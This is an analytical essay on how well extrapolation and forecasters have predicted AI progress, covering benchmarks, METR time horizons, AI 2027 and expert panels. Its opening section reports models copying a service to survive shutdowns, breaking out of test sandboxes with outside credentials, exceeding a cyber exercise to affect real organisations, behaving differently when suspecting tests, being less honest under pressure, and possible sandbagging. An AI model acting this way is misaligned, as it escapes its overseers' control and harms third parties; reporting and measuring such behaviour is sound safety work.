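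More capable models don't necessarily behave more dangerously. Liu and colleagues told 21 mostly older model variants to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The instructions didn't mention replication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved the service to a separate deployment in 70% of runs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 40%. But Sonnet 4 created too many copies in 90% of runs, compared with 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is debatable whether moving the service was misbehaviour, since the models had been told to keep it running. A higher score could therefore reflect skill, obedience or an inclination to survive.

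Anthropic has published a clearer series on how often models break out of a sandbox, an enclosure meant to stop them from reaching other systems. It tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside the sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

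| Model | Used outside login details or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Lack of skill can't explain the fall, because Mythos 5.2 is better at hacking than Mythos 5.1. Mozilla said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. A developer can train against a tendency it dislikes, or may strengthen it by accident if it rewards completing tasks at any cost, so the next value depends on decisions that a chart of past values doesn't show.

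A forecaster who had seen only the first two Mythos results could have predicted 3% for Mythos 5.2 by assuming the same fall in percentage points, or 11% by assuming the same proportional fall. The 3% forecast was almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the same method gives −15% for the next model.

The fall may also overstate the improvement. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure understates the rate in ordinary use. Other tendencies got worse. Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox less often than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

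AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate can't be added to the sandbox series because the task and the opportunities were different.

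A model's tendencies can distort measurements of its capability, because it might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing this, though the search could have missed a model that gave no sign of its intentions. Until researchers can rule out sandbagging, a rising line on a dangerous-capability chart is stronger evidence of risk than a flat line is of safety.

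### How the records compare

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems across all its subjects by late 2025, although it did not run every test on every system. The table combines AISI's records with those of the other main studies.

| Danger | Length of record | Models measured | Human baseline | Link to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models since 2023 at AISI, and since 2019 at Lyptus | Many of AISI's 30-plus, and others | Expert completion times, many of them estimates | Fairly direct: real flaws and simulated networks, but few tests with active defenders |
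| Biology | Models since 2022 on written tests; one large laboratory trial | Many on written tests; mid-2025 models in the trial | Experts on tests; novices without AI in the trial | Indirect: harmless substitutes for weapons work |
| Self-replication | Early 2023 to summer 2025 at AISI; May 2025 to March 2026 for whole attempts | Part of AISI's 30-plus; ten for whole attempts | None reported | Indirect: simplified tasks and undefended servers |
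| Persuasion | Two main studies, from December 2024 to November 2025 | 19 in one and seven in the other | Campaign videos, in one study | Real changes of opinion, but in paid surveys |
| Breaking out of a sandbox | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, June to November 2026 | Five | None reported | Artificial test, with a related incident affecting real organisations |

Only hacking and written biology tests have records long enough to support a trend line over several years, and the biology scores are only weakly linked to harm. Persuasion has almost the opposite problem, because researchers have measured its effect on tens of thousands of people but have barely measured how it changes over time. They could track that change fairly cheaply by repeating one experiment every year with the same issues, the same kind of participants and at least one old model. Air and colleagues have published their code,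 so anyone with the hardware can extend the self-replication series to new models.

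## Extrapolations published before the outcome

After the Mythos announcement, Amodei remarked that the exponential had been clear. He had made a forecast nearly three years earlier, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic had just spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether language models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are not available on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that "a straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

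That gives a window from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, shortly before the window opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards in its safety policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. By that standard the forecast was about right, or a little late.

But Anthropic took the step as a precaution, without having established that the model was over the threshold. The most direct evidence is less favourable to the forecast. In Active Site's laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it, so the models did not supply everything those novices were missing. The trial can't settle the question for attackers with some training, or for models released later in the forecast window.

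It is also hard to say what Amodei was extrapolating. He told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it (growing two- to fivefold a year), the speed of each chip (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). Together, these rates imply growth of between 5.7-fold and 20-fold a year, which is 32-fold over two years at the lower rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the higher rate. He did not explain in his testimony how either increase would affect the steps of weapon-making that AI could help with. Anthropic shared the details of its biology results only in private briefings, so outsiders could not have repeated the extrapolation or noticed it going wrong.

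Amodei also named hacking, chemistry and nuclear technology, but said only that he suspected similar misuse was possible there. Hacking ended up with the strongest evidence inside the window, because Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. He predicted roughly when companies would have to start worrying, but was probably wrong about which danger would arrive first.

### Dates from 2023 and 2024

Google DeepMind hired eight outside superforecasters for its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In late 2023, they estimated when frontier models would reach certain "critical capability levels", the company's term for its capability thresholds. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, company researcher Phuong (2024) summarised their answers as 2025 or 2027 for some of the levels.

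Those dates look sensible now, since Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in 2025 and OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating for hacking in September 2026. But they can't be scored much more precisely than that, because these are other companies' thresholds and Phuong's summary doesn't match dates to levels.

Phuong also explained why the company's own charts were hard to extend. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within about three months, and scores on most of the dangerous-capability tests rose by about 20%. Then a few weeks of work on getting more out of the models added roughly another 30%. A trend line through the raw scores would have combined progress in the models with effort by the testers.

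In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that extrapolated three trends. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year combined. The third trend was what he called "unhobbling", the gains from letting models use tools or reason at length. He judged that these trends had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and that another jump of the same size would produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

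He still has a year to be proved right. But nobody tested GPT-2 against preschoolers, so "another jump of the same size" can't be plotted on a chart, and people will probably still be arguing in 2028 about whether it happened. His prediction that openly available models would fade has clearly failed, since AISI now puts open-weight models only four to six months behind the frontier. The availability of open models affects danger because it determines who can use a capability once it exists, and he could not have predicted that by extrapolating compute.

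### Predicting a hacking score eleven months ahead

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al.) predicted January 2026 scores on three benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions.

The method first fits a straight line to leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and extends it to later release dates. It then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In a backtest on 38 models, the typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points, and using training compute in place of the date gave 19.7. But some of the backtest's windows were only two months long, while the real forecast reached eleven months ahead.

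For two of the benchmarks, they published two forecasts: a cautious one for models in a plain set-up, and one for the best results anyone would achieve. The table compares these with later results. The figure for SWE-bench Verified, a software test, comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the figure for Cybench is Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, plain set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Result in late 2025 |
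|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The Cybench forecast must have looked bold, because the best early-2025 score on Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*, which covers nine AI agents, is 25%, by OpenAI's o3-mini. The forecast would have looked almost perfect in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had just scored 60%. Opus 4.5 came out the following month and beat the forecast by 16 points.

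Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when the best set-ups would reach 90% on Cybench. Their central date was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, a digest of the company's report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges, but the model would score below 90% on the full set only if it failed all five of the others. It therefore almost certainly reached 90% ten months before the central date and two months before the interval began.

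The same method forecast slightly too high a score for ordinary programming. Both forecasts used the same predicted ratings, and an error in the ratings would have pushed both predicted scores in the same direction, so at least one of the S-curves was wrong. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that a perfect score was possible on both tests, but SWE-bench scores would level off sooner than the curve suggests if some of its tasks are faulty. They had also warned that reasoning models, then new, might make their forecasts too conservative, which seems to have happened for hacking.

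For the third benchmark, the AI research problems of RE-Bench, the forecast interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a range consistent with almost any pace of progress.

### A year along METR's line

Anyone could have extended METR's chart in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model. METR (2026) puts that model's time horizon at 56 minutes on its original tasks and 60 minutes on the revised ones, so one hour is a fair starting point. A seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about 3.3 hours after 12 months (2^(12/7)), and a four-month doubling time gives 8 hours.

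The table compares both lines with METR's estimates for three later models on the revised tasks. It counts whole months between releases.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
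| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The seven-month line is below the interval every time, while the four-month line is always inside it but below the central estimate. Going from one hour to 12 hours in a year means doubling every 3.3 months, and even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every five months. You get a seven-month doubling time only by combining the bottom of that interval with the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is 106 minutes.

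The miss is smaller when measured in dates. The seven-month line reaches 12 hours in March 2027, about 13 months after Opus 4.6 did, while the four-month line reaches that level only two or three months after the model.

The choice of tasks affects this verdict. On the original tasks, the seven-month line predicted 2.3 hours for Opus 4.5, and METR's interval was 1.8 to 21 hours, so in December 2025 the line looked low but had not been refuted. When METR revised its tasks the next month, the interval narrowed and the line fell outside it. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which changed the figures again.

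The trend line with a four-month doubling time also relies on hindsight. METR's 2025 report raised the possibility that horizons had been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based this on six data points and gave seven months as its headline figure.

At least one forecast of METR's results was too high. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* converts scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index into time horizons. The original prediction for Mythos Preview was an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, which was lowered to 4.6 hours after METR measured about 4. But METR had tested an early version of the model, so the original prediction may have been closer for the version Anthropic announced.

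### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, published her predictions for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Five weeks later, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, released in early February, which raised the longest horizon from 5 hours to 12. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year.

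Cotra explained the error on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, they would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She knew growth might have sped up, but the evidence was ambiguous, so she raised her median forecast only to 24 hours.

The table shows how much depended on that judgement. It extends METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 to the end of December 2026, using METR's doubling times for each period and each set of tasks.

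| Doubling time based on models since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Cotra's median is close to the 26 hours calculated from the original tasks for models since 2023. METR published its revision two weeks after her forecast, and the same calculation then gave 45 hours, above her 80th percentile. Her arithmetic was fine, but equally defensible choices of period and task set gave answers that differed by a factor of six, while her range from the 20th to the 80th percentile covered a factor of less than three. Still, such a range should miss two times in five, so a single miss is only weak evidence against her forecast.

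Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. The individual tasks worried her more than Opus 4.6's exact score, which she didn't take literally. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Cotra also gave a reason why the trend line for time horizons might soon become impossible to extrapolate. A month-long project is quite easy to split among several people, unlike a one-hour debugging job, which can't usefully be split. If AI models can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and hand out pieces of a project of any size, and time horizons would then rise sharply. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

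In November, METR estimated that recent models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so one more doubling by the end of December would bring the time horizon to about 80 hours. If so, Cotra's first forecast was too low and her correction slightly too high, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

### How accurate was AI 2027?

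The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes far more predictions than any of these, and the project's overall grades for it have varied. In February 2026, the project judged that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the figure was 70 to 90% by October, which would mean 13 to 17 months.

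Some of the apparent improvement comes from the scoring. The first grade averaged across categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the AI Futures Project thought counting each prediction equally would give compute too much weight. Equal counting would have produced a higher grade, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The later grade leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year, but the best model reached 74.5%.

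An average pace also hides errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that its leading company would be earning $18 billion a year at the end of 2025, when OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. It predicted $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The speed-up of AI research by AI, however, was behind schedule, mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Second Thoughts objects that this speed-up is the most important component of the forecast, so a good average that includes revenue and chips may be misleading. The objection is fair, because in the scenario AI research by AI makes everything else accelerate in 2027.

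The time-horizon prediction is the hardest to grade because the graph that the AI Futures Project originally published contained an error and showed a steeper trajectory than the scenario's underlying model produced. METR's 80% horizon closely matched the model's trajectory, advancing at 1.04 times its pace, but advanced at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph.

The model's forecast could match reality in early 2026 and be far too high by December, because its trajectory bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. It predicts an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If METR's figure of a working week is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, the current 80% horizon is around 8 hours. Another doubling by the end of the year would raise it to about 16 hours, less than a seventh of the forecast.

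*AI 2027* made only qualitative predictions about dangerous capabilities. Its fictional leading model of late 2025 is a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that real models were very strong at helping human hackers, but that their ability to hack alone was unclear. Mythos Preview resolved much of that doubt two months later. The AI Futures Project also judged the biology prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. The same precautionary evidence supports Amodei's testimony, and it has the same weakness here.

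Todd points out that the scenario described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, and that their median forecast was later. A pace somewhat below 100% is therefore less of a failure. The writers' current forecasts also depend on METR's chart. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised the tasks in its test.

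### Method, metric or luck

Todd underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks, although he was more bullish than most forecasters on both. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

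He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he set many of his forecasts between that trend and the older one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, though it represents as much progress as a much larger rise from a higher score. The logistic formula behind the Epoch index supports this second point, since on its scale going from 2% to 4% is equivalent to going from 10% to about 18%.

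This second mistake fits most of the benchmark results. Forecasts were too low for Cybench, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where models started near the bottom of the scale. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, where models already solved well over half the tasks and further gains were harder. A few benchmarks can't establish a rule, and Pimpale and colleagues went wrong despite using S-shaped curves. But the pattern suggests that some forecasters looked skilled or foolish mostly because of how high scores on their chosen metric already were when they made their forecasts.

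The first mistake raises the question of how much of a strong forecasting record could be luck. Someone who bet in early 2025 that the faster trend would last would have done well on METR's line, Epoch's index and the mathematics tests, but all three successes would have come from one correct guess about whether progress had sped up for good. There were only two main options, and the evidence for the faster one was thin at the time. The guess got much easier during 2025, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes at the end of that year.

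Todd also underestimated AI progress on a question that had no trend line to extrapolate. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new insights. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd could have taken FrontierMath scores as a warning, but only if he had known how far they would carry over to open problems.

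According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. The upper end is three times as long as they predicted, which is more than a little. Applying the same correction to Amodei's forecast of two to three years gives a date between 2025 and 2032 for AI to supply all the missing pieces of a biological weapon.

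## Forecasting panels, surveys and expressions of surprise

A single forecaster with a good record may have been lucky. When hundreds of people answer the same forecasting question with a set date, individual luck mostly cancels out, but shared errors remain. On AI benchmarks, the usual shared error has been underestimating progress.

### Two early contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best scores AI would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the 2022 forecasts with the results.

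| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The record MATH score came out on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked much better with an earlier deadline. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, to predict the score for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then, a score AI reached four years early.

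Forecasters had MATH results for only a couple of models, so it is hard to say what a simple extrapolation would have predicted. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. MATH scores rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about the same time, though the reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result.

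Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

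A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
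| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they had also thought each result unlikely. In the first round, held the same summer that Google's Minerva model reached 50% on MATH, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%. Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts than the superforecasters knew about Minerva when they answered, which may explain some of the experts' advantage.

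Superforecasters and experts both expected much faster progress than occurred on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat the algorithm. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm, so this result doesn't show that it would have beaten the forecasters on the AI questions alone.

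Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk, so being right about MATH is not a reason to give someone's view of AI's dangers extra weight.

Forecasters' record on AI progress is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and concluded that their forecasts were "just right" overall. Researchers in the 2022 survey did worse. They expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do so within months. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis for Open Philanthropy.

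### Benchmark forecasts since late 2024

By the end of 2024, some forecasters had adjusted their forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the best results by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
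|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far more accurate than those from 2021, and the FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record to 24%, so some respondents knew about that result when they answered. The respondents were also unusual, since most had come through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

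The hundreds of forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to danger. The fitted curve that Pimpale and colleagues published soon afterwards had nearly the same errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, so it also underestimated how quickly hacking scores would rise. Some forecasters guessed low partly because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring scrutiny.

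Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The medians were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Such forecasts are commonly scored by averaging the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, with an event that happened counted as 1 and lower scores being better. The medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but forecasters who did well on most benchmarks showed no comparable skill at predicting when a company would declare its models more dangerous.

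Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference, but both scores met or exceeded the median expert's 2030 forecast years early.

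LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts were also too low. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but respondents to the 2024 survey had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The choice of forecasters therefore made more difference than half a year of extra information.

It is uncertain how far off the FrontierMath forecasts were. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% that AI had reached by September isn't fully comparable with earlier scores. But the score of 40.7% at the end of 2025, before the update, is enough to show that the forecasts by Todd and most of the panel were too low.

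At the start of 2026, a forecaster could have extended FrontierMath scores on the logistic scale behind Epoch's index, where scores don't flatten as they near 100%. A line from 2% in late November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 gives about 87% for mid-September 2026. Starting the line a few weeks later, at o3's 24%, gives about 54%. Extrapolation would have done very well or quite badly, depending on whether the forecaster treated o3 as part of the trend or as its starting point.

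### Expecting the faster trend to end

Time horizons allow a cleaner comparison between a panel's forecast and a trend line. In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The table extends that figure to 31 December using METR's January doubling times. METR calculated these for 50% horizons but has found that 80% horizons grow at a similar rate.

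| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public, median | 3.0 hours | 255 days |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 197 days |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 131 days |
| Todd | 6 hours | 128 days |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 11 hours | 89 days |

All three groups expected slower growth than even METR's slowest trend, although the faster estimates had been public for three months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published its result for Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the result as 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam gives it as about 4 hours. By either figure, most or all of the growth the panel expected for the year had already occurred, with more than seven months left.

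The panel's longer-term answers implied a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. METR's November results suggest the best models may already be at around eight hours.

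Todd had made a similar error in early 2025, when the evidence was thin. The panel still seems to have leaned towards the older trend in April 2026, after more than a year of further evidence for the faster one. Some caution was reasonable, since exponential growth does end and METR's measurements were noisy. But a cautious forecaster could have kept the faster trend as the central estimate and widened the range below it.

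These answers also show that superforecasters no longer lag behind experts. In the 2022 tournament, they thought rapid progress much less likely than experts did. In 2026, their median forecasts for time horizons implied slightly faster progress than the experts' did. Todd still ranks superforecasters as the group that most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, but their views had been changing quickly. On a ten-point scale of how much technologies change society, their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

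### A Millennium Prize problem

The biggest recorded miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports.

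Other groups expected it sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first full report, gives the median expert's estimate for 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the estimate for 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) collects forecasts from only 17 people.

| Forecasters | Time of forecast | What AI has to do | Forecast |
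|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Solve such a problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | Solve one or substantially help | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Solve one independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |

LEAP's experts thought the achievement was possible and not especially distant, giving it a 20% chance by 2030. Spread evenly over time, that is still only about a 4 or 5% chance by September 2026. The Metaculus forecast is harder to score because its conditions require a journal to publish the proof, which can take years.

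In January 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive said he expected the company, working with a group of mathematicians, to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the next 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. LEAP experts who gave high probabilities often cited this remark, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company promotion. A different company solved the problem first, about two months after the 18 months ended. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with foreseeing AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, a prediction that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

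Mathematicians had stronger evidence by May 2026, when AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one contributor judged the proof good enough for a top journal and bet that progress in AI mathematics was not about to level off. The contributor also expected AI to solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The bet had no date or probability, but the Navier–Stokes result four months later showed that it was right about the direction.

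### Predictions that were too fast

The heads of AI companies have often erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth failure was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's much older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The prediction that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

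The low success rate, one in five, may partly reflect the site's deliberate focus on the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bold. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure. That is a fair way to score a date, but it doesn't distinguish a prediction that was slightly too early from one that was completely wrong.

The most ambitious forecasts are still unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. LEAP uses a somewhat different test, whether AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The companies'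 optimism has been a better guide than the experts' caution on narrow benchmarks, but it would be risky to assume the same for whole jobs.

Todd and most of the other forecasters he scored expected no large change in GDP or employment from AI by now, and none has appeared. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected.

AI companies' revenue grew much faster than people expected. The median respondent in the 2024 survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected with a median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Large revenue is compatible with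 small effects on GDP, because even $100 billion is small compared with the output of a large economy.

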